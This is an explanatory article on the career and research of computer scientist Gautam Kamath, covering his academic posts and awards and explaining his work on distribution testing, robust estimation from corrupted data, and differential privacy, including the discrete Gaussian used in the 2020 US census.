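# The career and research of Gautam Kamath

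## Education, academic posts and honours

Gautam Kamath is a computer scientist who works on statistics and machine learning when some of the data are corrupt or must stay private. Since autumn 2026 he has been an assistant professor at the Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences at New York University (NYU). *Welcome Courant's Newest Faculty Members (AY 2026-27)* (2026) lists his interests as trustworthy algorithms, statistics and machine learning. Before joining NYU, he taught for seven years at the University of Waterloo in Ontario.

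Kamath's research has centred on three fields. Distribution testing uses samples to decide whether an unknown probability distribution has a given property or is far from having it. An example is deciding whether a die is fair by rolling it. Robust estimation means estimating a quantity such as a mean accurately even when someone has arbitrarily altered a fraction of the data. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that an algorithm's output hardly depends on any one person's data. Kamath began working on the first two as a student at MIT, and most of his work in Canada has involved the third.

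### Cornell and MIT

Kamath graduated from Cornell University in 2012 with a bachelor's degree in computer science and in electrical and computer engineering, according to the people page of The Salon, the research group he leads. Cornell also gave him its Computer Science Prize for Academic Excellence, which the Vector Institute's profile of him lists as a highlight.

As an undergraduate at Cornell, Kamath did research with Robert Kleinberg, a computer scientist on the faculty. This led to a paper on how neighbourhoods segregate, which they wrote with Christina Brandt and Nicole Immorlica. The paper lists its authors alphabetically, as is customary in theoretical computer science, so the order doesn't indicate Kamath's share of the work.

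The paper concerns a model that the economist Thomas Schelling introduced in 1969. People of two races live side by side, and each person moves if less than a certain fraction of their nearest neighbours, say half, are of the same race. In Schelling's small simulations, people who would have accepted an even mix ended up, on average, with about 80% of their neighbours like themselves. Later theorists made the model easier to analyse by letting people occasionally make moves that left them worse off, and generally concluded that complete segregation was inevitable in the long run.

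In *An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation* (2012), Brandt, Immorlica and colleagues placed *n* people on a ring and randomly assigned each person one of two types. A person is happy if at least half of their 2*w* nearest neighbours, *w* on each side, are of the same type. At each step, a random pair of unhappy people, one of each type, trade places. They proved that with high probability the trading eventually stops, and that the average length of a single-type stretch is then at most polynomial in *w* and does not depend on *n*.

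The proof rests on firewalls, which are runs of *w* + 1 people of one type. Everyone in a firewall shares a type with at least *w* of their 2*w* neighbours, which is half, so nobody in it ever wants to leave and the run is permanent. Lopsided stretches are common in the random starting arrangement, and each has a chance of at least one over a polynomial in *w* of becoming a firewall. So firewalls of both types very probably form within a distance polynomial in *w* on either side of any given person, and a firewall of one type limits how far a stretch of the other can spread.

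The theorem applies to one dimension and a tolerance of exactly one half. It does not contradict Schelling's simulations on a line, which had only 60 agents, but it is a reason not to treat them as a forecast for a large city. *Unperturbed Schelling segregation in two or three dimensions* (2015), by other mathematicians, calls the result a breakthrough and studies the two-dimensional grid, which Brandt and colleagues had named as their most ambitious open problem.

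Kamath then joined the theory of computing group at MIT, where Constantinos Daskalakis supervised him. He received a master's degree (SM) in 2014 and a PhD in 2018, both in electrical engineering and computer science. His master's thesis, *On Learning and Covering Structured Distributions*, deals with Poisson multinomial distributions, which describe how often each outcome occurs when many dice, not necessarily identical, are rolled. Kamath constructed a "cover" for this family, a list of distributions that includes a close match for each member, and the cover provides a way to learn an unknown member from samples. His doctoral thesis, *Modern challenges in distribution testing*, is about distribution testing, the first of his three fields. By then he had also co-written the 2016 paper on robust estimation that remains his most cited work.

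### Berkeley, Waterloo and The Salon

Kamath spent the academic year 2018–19 at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. He took part in two semester-long research programmes there, Foundations of Data Science in the fall of 2018 and Data Privacy: Foundations and Applications in the spring of 2019, according to the University of Waterloo's profile, *Gautam Kamath*. Some biographies call him a "Simons-Berkeley Research Fellow" and others a "Microsoft Research Fellow". Both titles refer to the same appointment, since the Microsoft fellowship was part of the Simons-Berkeley scheme, as the biography at IEEE TV, *Gautam Kamath*, shows.

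In July 2019 he joined Waterloo's David R. Cheriton School of Computer Science as an assistant professor, and he still held that rank when he left. A 2023 university notice, *Mario Ghossoub and Gautam Kamath receive Golden Jubilee Research Excellence Awards*, lists him as an associate professor, but this is almost certainly a mistake, because Waterloo's announcements from 2024, 2025 and 2026 all list him as an assistant professor.

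At Waterloo he led The Salon, a group of postdoctoral fellows, graduate students and undergraduates who study statistics, algorithms, learning and optimization. Its doctoral students included Argyris Mouzakis, who worked between theoretical computer science and probability, and Matthew Regehr, who worked on how to account for the privacy that an algorithm uses up. Jimmy Di studied machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen data. Several students won prizes, including Mahbod Majid, a master's student who received the mathematics faculty's graduate research award in 2023, and Nicholas Vadivelu, an undergraduate who was a runner-up for a 2022 award from the Computing Research Association, a North American body.

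### The Canada CIFAR AI Chair and the move to New York

On 27 April 2023 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) named Kamath one of eight new Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, and he became a faculty member of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, at the same time. He probably had a looser tie to Vector before that, because an undated tutorial biography, IWCIT's *Gautam Kamath*, describes him as a "faculty affiliate".

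The chair is research funding for a named person, who keeps a post at a Canadian university, belongs to one of three national institutes (Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal or Vector) and receives the money for five years, according to CIFAR's *Strengthening Canada's AI talent ecosystem* (2025). The money pays for research and for training students, and comes from the federal government through the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. The April 2021 federal budget set aside $162.2 million of the strategy's $443.8 million to attract and keep academics, as Hemmadi (2023) reported in *CIFAR names 8 new research chairs under renewed Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*.

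Kamath's Canada CIFAR AI Chair is a selective award, though not a rare one. The 2023 round brought the number of chairs to 126 (Sandusky, 2023, *Canada's AI leadership strengthened through new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*), and by May 2026 there were 143 (Davidson, 2026, *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*). Five of his colleagues at the Cheriton School had held one before him. CIFAR's announcement highlighted his work on practical methods for training models that preserve privacy and withstand bad data. Waterloo's announcement, *Gautam Kamath among eight Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* (2023), cited his contributions to differential privacy, machine learning and statistics.

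The programme is meant to bring leading researchers to Canada and keep those already there. Kamath left after a little over three years in the chair. In April 2026, NYU Courant's *Gautam Kamath Receives 2026 Presburger Award* (2026) announced that he would join its computer science faculty that autumn and that The Salon would also be based there.

Kamath's Canadian appointments seem to have ended when he moved to Courant. Courant's notice of 31 August 2026 describes the Waterloo post, the Vector post and the chair in the past tense, and mentions no continuing affiliation. CIFAR's online list of chairs still placed him at Waterloo and Vector in July 2026, before he moved. The chairs go to people at Canadian universities, so his is unlikely to have continued after he took a full-time appointment in New York. He could more easily have kept an unpaid link with Vector, but neither institution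 has listed one since the move.

### Honours

Waterloo's Faculty of Mathematics gave Kamath its Golden Jubilee Research Excellence Award in 2023, along with Mario Ghossoub. The faculty created the $2,500 prize in 2017, its fiftieth year, and gives it annually to one or two early or mid-career members for their research contributions in general. Among Kamath's contributions, the University of Waterloo's *Gautam Kamath receives Faculty of Math Golden Jubilee Research Excellence Award* (2023) lists first his part in finding a fast algorithm for robustly estimating a mean when each data point has many coordinates, a problem for which statisticians had known slow methods for four decades.

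"The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy" was the sole winner of the 2024 Caspar Bowden Award for outstanding research in privacy-enhancing technologies. The award dates from 2003 and carries $3,000, and winners receive it at the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium. Kamath wrote the paper with Clément Canonne of the University of Sydney and Thomas Steinke of Google DeepMind. They presented it at a machine learning conference in 2020 and published it in the *Journal of Privacy and Confidentiality* in 2022.

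The paper addresses a practical flaw in a standard way to achieve differential privacy, which is to add random noise to an answer before releasing it, often noise from the bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. The bell curve is continuous, so a computer can only approximate its values. Ilya Mironov, another computer scientist, had shown that if this is done carelessly, the last digits of the noisy answer may reveal the true one. Canonne, Kamath and Steinke used a version of the bell curve that takes only whole-number values. They proved that it gives the same level of privacy and accuracy as the continuous one, and showed how a computer can draw from it exactly and efficiently.

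The US Census Bureau used the method in the 2020 census to protect the records of more than 300 million people. Daniel Kifer of Pennsylvania State University, who nominated the paper, called it "one of the most important papers for differential privacy deployment of all time", according to the University of Waterloo's *Gautam Kamath and colleagues win 2024 Caspar Bowden PET Award* (2024). As the nominator, Kifer had reason to praise the paper, but the census is strong evidence for his claim, because few theoretical papers are used on that scale or within a year or two of appearing.

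In the same year, Kamath shared a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In May 2025 he received the Ontario Early Researcher Award, a research grant. The province provided $140,000 and Waterloo added $50,000 to support one doctoral and two master's students over five years in work on algorithms that protect privacy. Nine Waterloo researchers received the award that year, according to the University of Waterloo's *Gautam Kamath receives Ontario Early Researcher Award* (2025). His Vector profile also lists an earlier grant, a Discovery Accelerator Supplement from NSERC, Canada's federal science funder.

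The Presburger Award carries more weight outside Canada. The European Association for Theoretical Computer Science (EATCS) has given it each year since 2010 to a young scientist for outstanding published work in the field. In April 2026 it went jointly to Kamath and to Vincent Cohen-Addad, whom the committee honoured chiefly for algorithms that sort data into clusters. A month later NYU announced that Kamath had also received the 2026 Gödel Prize, which many regard as the highest honour in theoretical computer science.

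EATCS's *Presburger Award 2026* (2026) gives the committee's reasons for the award, starting with robust estimation. The committee credited Kamath with the first efficient estimators for high-dimensional data whose accuracy is essentially the best possible when an adversary has corrupted part of the sample, and with helping to launch a research area. It then named his results on estimation and testing under differential privacy, and the connections he found between privacy and robustness. The citation, which does not mention the census algorithm, also praises his mentoring, organizing and expository writing.

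Such an award citation has to focus on one person, although the work was joint. The University of Waterloo's *Gautam Kamath receives EATCS Presburger Award* (2026) makes this clearer by attributing the 2016 paper to Kamath "and his collaborators". That paper had more than 660 citations by April 2026. No paper from the 2016 Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science, a leading theory conference, or from any later one had more. His publications together had more than 6,800 citations, up from about 5,300 eleven months earlier.

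## Doctoral work at MIT on testing distributions and on corrupted data

Kamath worked on two separate problems as a doctoral student. His work on distribution testing, mainly with Daskalakis, became his thesis. His work on robust estimation, with five other researchers, led to the 2016 paper that won the Gödel Prize in 2026.

### Testing a distribution from few samples

Distribution testing grew out of property testing, a field of computer science that began with methods for checking programs, as Canonne explains in *A Survey on Distribution Testing* (2015). Statisticians had been testing hypotheses for over a century, but most of their theory describes what happens as the number of samples goes to infinity, so it is little help when there are more possible outcomes than samples.

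The formal problem starts with an unknown distribution *p* over *n* outcomes and a class of distributions, such as all those whose probabilities never increase from one outcome to the next. The distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, known as total variation distance. For a chosen distance α, a tester must do two things:

- accept with probability at least 2/3 if *p* belongs to the class;
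- reject with probability at least 2/3 if *p* is at distance α or more from every member of the class.

If *p* is outside the class but less than α away from it, the tester may give either answer. Repeating the test and taking the majority answer can make errors as rare as desired. The sample complexity is the number of samples a tester needs to meet both requirements for every *p*.

In *Optimal Testing for Properties of Distributions*, Acharya, Daskalakis and Kamath (2015) determined, up to a constant factor, how many samples are needed to test for several classes of distributions that statisticians use often. About √*n*/α² samples are enough to test whether a distribution is monotone, has a single peak, or is log-concave (part of a family of single-peaked distributions that includes the binomial), and no tester can use substantially fewer. For monotone distributions, the best earlier tester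 needed at least √*n* log *n*/α⁴ samples. Gregory and Paul Valiant had already proved that about √*n*/α² samples are also enough to test whether *p* equals a particular known distribution, and the 2015 paper gave a simpler proof.

Learning an arbitrary distribution over *n* outcomes to within a distance α takes about *n*/α² samples. With a million outcomes and α = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, learning the distribution takes about 10⁸ samples, while testing whether it is uniform takes about 10⁵. If it is uniform, about 90% of the outcomes never appear among those 10⁵ samples, so the test can give an answer with almost no information about most individual probabilities.

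Counting repeated outcomes makes this possible. A set of 10⁵ samples contains about five billion pairs. Under the uniform distribution, each pair matches with probability one in a million, so we expect about 5,000 matches. A distribution at distance 0.1 from uniform gives at least 5,200 on average. The count fluctuates randomly by only about 70, so we can distinguish the two cases. In general, with *m* samples, the expected number of extra matches grows like *m*²α²/*n* and the fluctuation like *m*/√*n*, so the first exceeds the second once *m* reaches about √*n*/α².

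The tester in the 2015 paper adapts the chi-squared test, which Karl Pearson invented in 1900. Suppose that the hypothesis is a known distribution *q*, and that outcome *i* appears *Nᵢ* times where *q* predicts *mqᵢ*. Pearson's statistic adds up (*Nᵢ* − *mqᵢ*)²/*mqᵢ* over all outcomes. Acharya and colleagues subtracted the count itself from each squared difference:

*Z* = Σ [(*Nᵢ* − *mqᵢ*)² − *Nᵢ*] / *mqᵢ*

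If the number of samples follows a Poisson distribution with mean *m*, the squared difference has an average of *mpᵢ* + *m*²(*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*)². The first term is counting noise, which is present even when the hypothesis is true. Since *Nᵢ* has an average of *mpᵢ*, subtracting it removes this term from the average. The average of *Z* is then *m* times Σ(*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*)²/*qᵢ*, the chi-squared distance between *p* and *q*. The sum leaves out outcomes with probability below α/50*n* under *q*, because dividing by such small numbers would magnify the noise. The tester accepts if *Z* is at most *m*α²/10.

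A class such as the monotone distributions has infinitely many members, so the tester can't compare *p* with each one. It first learns a candidate *q* from a small number of samples, assuming that *p* belongs to the class. It then computes whether *q* is close to the class, which requires no more samples, and rejects if it isn't. Finally, it uses *Z* to compare *p* with *q*. If *p* is in the class, *Z* averages at most *m*α²/500, and if *p* is far from the class, it averages at least *m*α²/5, so the threshold separates the two cases.

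Because *q* is only an approximation, the comparison has to tolerate a small error in it. Valiant and Valiant had proved that tolerating a small total variation distance takes about *n*/log *n* samples, which would remove most of the saving in samples. Acharya and colleagues avoided this by making *q* close to *p* in chi-squared distance, a stricter requirement that can still be met with few samples for these classes. For log-concave distributions, learning *q* takes about 1/α⁵ samples regardless of the number of outcomes, so the √*n*/α² rate holds only when *n* is large enough for the chosen α.

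"Optimal" here also means optimal only up to constant factors, which matter a lot when a dataset is small. *Improving Pearson's chi-squared test* (2023) describes a later test that performs much closer to the best possible. In one example with unequal probabilities, the later test's error rate stayed below 10% where Pearson's test gave practically no information.

### The thesis

The 2015 paper answers one of the six questions Kamath asked in *Modern challenges in distribution testing*, which is whether one can efficiently test if a distribution belongs to a given class. He also asked how to test when the model is slightly wrong, how the difficulty of testing changes with the measure of distance, how to test data with many variables, how to test sensitive data while protecting privacy, and whether a tester that can choose where to sample needs less data.

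Data with many variables are hard to test because the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables already have more than a billion combinations, and even the square root of the number of combinations grows exponentially. Kamath and his co-authors showed that testing requires far fewer samples for the Ising model, a distribution from physics in which variables influence one another in pairs. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing in the Modern Age*, a talk he gave the year before he graduated, Kamath (2017) credited his testing results to joint work with Daskalakis, Jayadev Acharya, Bryan Cai, Nishanth Dikkala and John Wright.

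None of the six questions in the thesis abstract is about estimating a quantity from corrupted data. The closest is about testing with a slightly wrong model, which gives a yes or no answer, not an estimate. The work that won the Gödel Prize therefore seems to have been separate from the thesis.

### Why corrupted data are hard in high dimensions

Kamath wrote the 2016 paper with Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane, Jerry Li, Ankur Moitra and Alistair Stewart. Li was a fellow doctoral student at MIT, and Moitra was on the faculty there. Kamath and Li did part of the work as interns at Microsoft Research Cambridge, and Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart did part of theirs at the University of Edinburgh.

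In the basic version of their problem, someone draws points from a Gaussian distribution in *d* dimensions, so each point has *d* coordinates. An adversary with unlimited computing power inspects the points and replaces a fraction η of them with anything it likes. The task is to estimate the mean of the original distribution.

The ordinary average fails because a single point, if far enough away, can move it anywhere. In one dimension the median solves the problem. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) considers the obvious extensions to many dimensions. The median of each coordinate has an error of about η, and these errors combine to η√*d*. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can also be off by η√*d*. The Tukey median, which dates from the 1970s, is accurate, but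 the best known algorithms for it take time exponential in *d*.

Throwing away points that look too far from the mean doesn't help enough either. In 10,000 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlation between coordinates (an "identity covariance"), a genuine point typically lies at a distance of √10,000 = 100 from the mean, because 10,000 small deviations add up. If the adversary replaces 10% of the points and puts them all at distance 100 in one direction, their distance looks normal. Yet they shift the average by 0.1 × 100 = 10, or ten standard deviations in that direction.

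However, the false points raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 901, since a tenth of the data now sits 100 away from the rest and 0.1 × 0.9 × 100² = 900. An adversary who keeps the false points at a normal length can move the mean far only by lining them up in one direction, which inflates the variance.

### The filter

The algorithm that follows from this is called a filter. It uses the covariance matrix, a table of variances and correlations from which one can compute the variance in any direction. For a Gaussian with identity covariance, it works as follows:

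1. Discard any points that are absurdly far from the others.
2. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining points, and find the direction in which the variance differs most from 1. This takes a standard eigenvalue computation.
3. If the difference is at most a constant times η log(1/η), stop and output the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction. Find a cutoff beyond which there are clearly more points than a Gaussian would produce, delete everything beyond it, and go back to step 2.

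In the example, the genuine points are about 10 away from the distorted mean along the suspicious direction, and the false ones are 90 away. The paper's formula gives a cutoff between about 30 and 90. One pass deletes all the false points and almost none of the genuine ones, the variance falls back to about 1, and the algorithm outputs a good estimate of the mean. The filter repeats because a cleverer adversary would spread the false points over several directions. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that each pass deletes more false points than genuine ones, and that the filter needs at most about *d* passes, up to logarithmic factors.

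Stopping at step 3 is safe because a small extra variance limits how far the false points can shift the mean. If the false points lie at an average distance *D* along some direction, they shift the mean by about η*D* and add at least about η*D*² to the variance. Once the extra variance is no more than η log(1/η), *D* can't be much more than √log(1/η), so the shift can't be much more than η√log(1/η). The adversary can cause an error of that size anyway by deleting genuine points from one tail.

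The guaranteed error for the mean is therefore a constant times η√log(1/η), which does not depend on *d*. For η = 0.1 and 10,000 dimensions, η√log(1/η) is about 0.15, while η√*d* is 10. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the filter needs *d*/η² samples, or a million in this example. Later work by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart gave evidence that no efficient algorithm can reduce the error by more than a constant factor.

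The guarantee depends on knowing what clean data look like. If the covariance is unknown, a large variance might be natural, so the algorithm must first estimate the covariance. It subtracts the points from one another in pairs to cancel the mean, then looks for anomalies in the fourth moments (averages of fourth-degree products of the coordinates), much as the basic filter does in the variance. It uses this estimate to rescale the data and then runs the filter for the mean. The resulting Gaussian is within a constant times η log^(3/2)(1/η) of the true one in total variation distance. This takes about *d*²/η² samples, or 10¹⁰ for 10,000 dimensions and 10% corruption.

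The proofs also require η to be below some small constant, and the guarantees are weaker for more complicated families. For a mixture of two distributions over strings of independent bits, the error bound is of order η^(1/6), so it allows an error of about 0.1 even if only one point in a million is corrupted.

Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala independently reached similar results at the same time. Their method worked for more types of distribution, but its error for a Gaussian grew slowly with the dimension *d*, as √log *d*.

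### From theorem to practice

In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) reported that a straightforward implementation of their 2016 algorithm often removed no outliers in realistic cases, because the cutoffs in the proof were so conservative. They adjusted the cutoff automatically until the filter deleted roughly the expected fraction of points. They also proved that the filter needs far fewer samples than the original analysis suggested, and that it can estimate the mean of non-Gaussian data to within a constant times σ√η if the variance in every direction is at most σ².

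In one experiment, they estimated a covariance matrix in up to 100 dimensions with 5% of the data corrupted. In the higher dimensions, the filter's error was only about 0.0001 larger than the error from using the clean points alone. The method of Lai, Rao and Vempala had an excess error between 0.1 and 2. The data were synthetic and the researchers chose the corruptions themselves, so the filter might do worse against a determined adversary.

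They also tested the filter on real genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. An earlier study had found that plotting these people along the two main directions of genetic variation roughly reproduces a map of Europe. Adding false points ruined the map, and the filter mostly restored it. But the filter also removed some of the real people, especially those from Eastern Europe and from Turkey, which had only four people in the data. This is a drawback for anyone studying minorities, because a small group that differs from the majority can look like corruption.

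The next step was to protect the training of a model, which fits many parameters at once. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applied the filter to gradients. A data point's gradient describes how changing each parameter would change the model's error on that point, and so how strongly and in which direction the point influences the parameters. Sever trains a model in the usual way, computes every point's gradient, and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It then deletes some of the points with the most extreme gradients in that direction and retrains, repeating the process until it finds no more points to delete. Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, joined the group for this paper, and Moitra did not take part.

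One motivation was data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data to change how the trained model behaves. A spam filter trained on emails from the energy company Enron had a test error of 3% without corruption. With 1% of the data corrupted, the error was 7.4% using Sever and between 13.4% and 20.5% using the other defences.

Sever's theoretical guarantee holds if the genuine gradients don't vary too much, and its error bound doesn't grow with the number of parameters. The guarantee covers neural networks, but for them it ensures only that training ends near a point where small changes to the parameters bring little improvement, and the model at that point may not be good. The paper's two main applications used simpler models, the spam classifier and a linear regression for drug design.

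### The 2026 Gödel Prize

The Gödel Prize is a $5,000 award for a paper. EATCS and SIGACT, the theory group of the Association for Computing Machinery, have given it every year since 1993. In 2026 it went to all six authors for the version of *Robust Estimators* published in the *SIAM Journal on Computing* in 2019. They received it at the 2026 International Colloquium on Automata, Languages, and Programming, according to the Allen School (2026), the computer science school at the University of Washington where Li now teaches.

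EATCS's *The 2026 Gödel Prize* (2026) lists the six-member committee's three main reasons for the award. First, the paper settled a longstanding question by showing that an efficient algorithm can learn a high-dimensional distribution from corrupted data without losing accuracy as the dimension grows. Second, the committee called the principle behind the filter "striking and elegant". This principle is that corruption which distorts the mean must show up in the variance. Third, the committee credited the paper with helping to launch modern algorithmic robust statistics.

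The emphasis on accuracy that doesn't depend on the dimension also distinguishes the paper from the simultaneous work of Lai, Rao and Vempala. The paper helped launch a field, and researchers soon extended its methods to regression, clustering and data in which most of the points are corrupt. Diakonikolas and Kane have since written a book on the subject, *Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*.

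## Differential privacy and its link to robust estimation

One question in Kamath's thesis was how to test a distribution when the samples are sensitive personal data. This work led him to differential privacy, and he later helped show that robust estimators can be turned into private ones.

### The definition and a worked example

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. It is a property of an algorithm that uses randomness. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. An algorithm *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours *X* and *X*′ and every set *S* of possible outputs,

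P[*M*(*X*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · P[*M*(*X*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

The privacy parameter ε bounds how much one person's data can change the output probabilities. At ε = 0.1, changing one record can raise the probability of an outcome by at most about 11%, and at ε = 1 the change can nearly triple that probability. The small number δ allows for some failure of this bound. Researchers call the guarantee "pure" if δ is zero and "approximate" otherwise. Concentrated differential privacy lies between the two in strength.

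Suppose a researcher wants to publish the average of 1,000 values between 0 and 1, with ε = 1. Changing one value moves the average by at most 0.001, which is called the average's sensitivity. The researcher adds noise from the Laplace distribution, whose density at a distance *x* from its centre is proportional to *e*^(−*x*/*b*). The scale *b* is the sensitivity divided by ε, or 0.001. Moving the centre by 0.001 then changes the density at any point by a factor of at most *e*, which the definition allows at ε = 1.

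This noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0014. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average varies by about 0.009 from one sample of 1,000 people to the next, so the noise increases the total error by only about 1%.

The task gets much harder if the range is unknown. In *Privately Learning High-Dimensional Distributions*, Kamath, Li and colleagues (2018) considered values with variance 1 whose mean lies between −*R* and *R*. If *R* is 1,000, one record could move the average of 1,000 values by about 2, so the noise needs a scale of about 2, while the sampling error is only 0.03. It takes about *R*² records, a million here, to bring the noise down to roughly the size of the sampling error.

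Many dimensions cause a similar problem, because one record can move every coordinate of the average at once. The standard method shortens any very long record and then adds noise. Hopkins, Kamath and Majid explain in *Efficient Mean Estimation with Pure Differential Privacy* (2021) that, with Laplace noise, this method needs about *d*^1.5 records in *d* dimensions to give a useful answer. The ordinary average needs about *d*. In 10,000 dimensions, that is a million records instead of 10,000.

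### From private testing to private learning

Kamath's first paper on privacy, *Priv'IT* (Cai, Daskalakis and Kamath, 2017), is about distribution testing. It studies how many samples a test with pure differential privacy needs to tell whether an unknown distribution equals a known one or is at least α away from it. Without privacy, about √*n*/α² samples are enough for a distribution over *n* possible outcomes.

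Adding Laplace noise to the count of each outcome works poorly because the test relies on a few outcomes that appear twice among many that never appear, and the noise hides them. The number of samples needed then grows like *n*^(3/4) instead of √*n*. For a million outcomes, that is about 30,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring the other factors. Leaving the counts alone and rejecting with a probability that rises gradually with the chi-squared statistic *Z* from the 2015 paper isn't private, because a single record can change *Z* too much.

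Cai and his co-authors combined the two ideas. Their test first adds noise to the counts and rejects if any noisy count is very far from what the known distribution predicts. If none is, one record can change *Z* only slightly, so the test can safely accept or reject at random, with odds set by *Z*. Once ε is at least about √α, the test needs no more samples than the non-private one, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier work on private testing had mostly studied the limit as the number of samples goes to infinity. By 2018, two other groups had found essentially optimal private tests.

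Kamath began the 2018 paper on learning distributions as a student and finished it during his year at the Simons Institute. His co-authors were Jerry Li, Vikrant Singhal and Jonathan Ullman. He and Ullman, who was at Northeastern University, have written at least eight papers together, including an introduction to private statistics.

They wanted to learn a *d*-dimensional Gaussian, including its covariance matrix, when its variance in each direction could be anywhere between 1 and a large number κ. The simple method is to shorten implausibly long records, compute the covariance matrix and add noise to every entry. But the noise has to be large enough to hide a record that lies far out in a direction with variance κ, so it overwhelms the variance in directions where that variance is near 1 unless there are about κ*d*² records.

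Kamath and colleagues got round this with a technique they called recursive private preconditioning:

1. Compute a noisy covariance matrix. It is too rough to publish as an answer, but it is reliable for directions with a large variance.
2. If the noisy variance in a direction is above κ/2, the true variance must be large too, so shrink the data along that direction. In the other directions, the true variance can't be much more than κ/2.
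3. Rescale the data. The variance in every direction is now between 1 and 0.7κ.
4. Repeat with the new, smaller bound, which allows less noise.

Starting from κ = 1,000,000, about 20 rounds bring the bound below 1,000. The simple method then works on the rescaled data. To reach a total variation distance of α, the procedure needs about *d*²/α² + *d*²/(αε) records, plus a term that grows only with the square root of log κ and log *R*. Learning without privacy already takes about *d*²/α² records, so privacy adds few records unless ε is smaller than α or the bounds are extremely large. The algorithm satisfies concentrated, not pure, differential privacy. It protects people whatever the data look like, though its accuracy depends on the data being Gaussian.

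At the Simons Institute, Kamath also worked with Mark Bun, another fellow there, and two visitors, Thomas Steinke and Zhiwei Steven Wu. In *Private Hypothesis Selection* (Bun et al., 2019), they studied how to choose from *m* candidate distributions one that is close to the distribution that produced the data. The usual method is a tournament that compares every pair of candidates to see which explains the data better. Every comparison uses the same data, so changing one record could reverse all the results.

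They scored each candidate by the smallest number of records that would have to be changed for it to lose a match. Changing one record changes this score by at most 1, however many matches there are. The algorithm then uses the exponential mechanism, which picks a candidate at random with a probability that grows exponentially with its score.

The algorithm needs about log *m*/α² + log *m*/(αε) samples, where the first term is again the number needed without privacy. Going from a thousand candidates to a million only doubles the number of samples. If the best candidate is at distance α from the truth, the algorithm finds one within little more than 3α. No method that has to pick from the list can guarantee better than 3α, even without privacy.

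The method can privately learn any family of distributions that has a finite cover by selecting from that cover, the kind of list Kamath had built in his master's thesis. Gaussians have a finite cover only if their range is bounded. The method is also slow, because the number of matches grows like *m*² and a cover for Gaussians is exponentially large in the dimension. Bun and colleagues conjectured that the time could be made roughly proportional to *m*, and other researchers achieved this in *Nearly-Linear Time Private Hypothesis Selection with the Optimal Approximation Factor* (2025).

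### Noise on a finite computer

A computer can only approximate continuous noise. The numbers it can store are unevenly spaced, so the results it can produce by adding noise to an answer depend on the answer. An output may be possible if the true count is 70 but impossible if it is 71, which violates pure differential privacy for any value of ε.

Mironov demonstrated this flaw in 2012. Canonne, Kamath and Steinke explain in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (2020) that it let an attacker quickly reconstruct an entire dataset while the system recorded almost no loss of privacy. Open-source software still contained the flaw in 2020.

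The discrete Gaussian produces only whole numbers, each with probability proportional to *e*^(−*x*²/2σ²), where *x* is the number. Adding discrete Gaussian noise to a count gives the same level of concentrated differential privacy as adding continuous Gaussian noise with the same σ. One person can change a count by at most 1, and σ = 10 is then enough for approximate differential privacy with ε = 0.53 and δ = one in a million. The discrete noise is no less accurate, because its variance is at most σ², the variance of the continuous noise. Canonne and colleagues' sampling method uses only random bits and arithmetic on whole numbers and fractions. Other exact methods already existed. They considered their method simpler but did not count it among their main contributions.

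A discrete version of Laplace noise already existed, and in 2020 the US Census Bureau was planning to use it. But Gaussian noise produces fewer extreme errors, and it needs a smaller variance when an algorithm answers many questions about the same people. The Bureau changed its plan, and the algorithm that protected the redistricting data used the discrete Gaussian, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), which cites Canonne and colleagues. The Bureau also used an exact sampler for the later release of demographic and housing data, according to its code documentation.

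The redistricting tables required nearly 12 billion counts of people, one for each combination of census block, type of household, voting age, race and Hispanic origin. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022), the Bureau's technical description, explains that the noisy counts were unbiased but the published ones were not. The Bureau adjusted the noisy counts to make them consistent and nonnegative, which tends to raise counts whose true value is zero. It also published each state's total population without noise, so the privacy guarantee doesn't cover those totals.

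### Turning a robust estimator into a private one

In 2009, Dwork and Jing Lei observed that robust estimators are a good starting point for private ones, since both limit the influence of individual records. Differential privacy sets a strict limit for any dataset, but the limit is useful only when no more than about 1/ε records change, whereas robust estimation tolerates changes to a fixed fraction of the records if the rest come from a well-behaved distribution. A robust estimator may not be private at all. For example, the median of an odd number of values is one person's exact value.

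*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (2022) gave a general way to convert robust estimators into differentially private ones. Kamath wrote it with his student Mahbod Majid and with Samuel Hopkins and Shyam Narayanan of MIT. They presented it in 2023 at the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference.

The conversion scores each possible answer by the smallest number of records that would have to change for the robust estimator to give that answer, or one very close to it. It then draws an answer at random with probability proportional to *e*^(−ε × score).

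For the median of 1,001 values, for example, an answer separated from the median by 30 people's values has a score of about 30. At ε = 0.5, that answer is less than a millionth as likely to be chosen as the median itself.

Changing one record changes every score by at most 1, so each answer's weight and the total weight each change by a factor of at most *e*^ε. The result therefore satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter 2ε.

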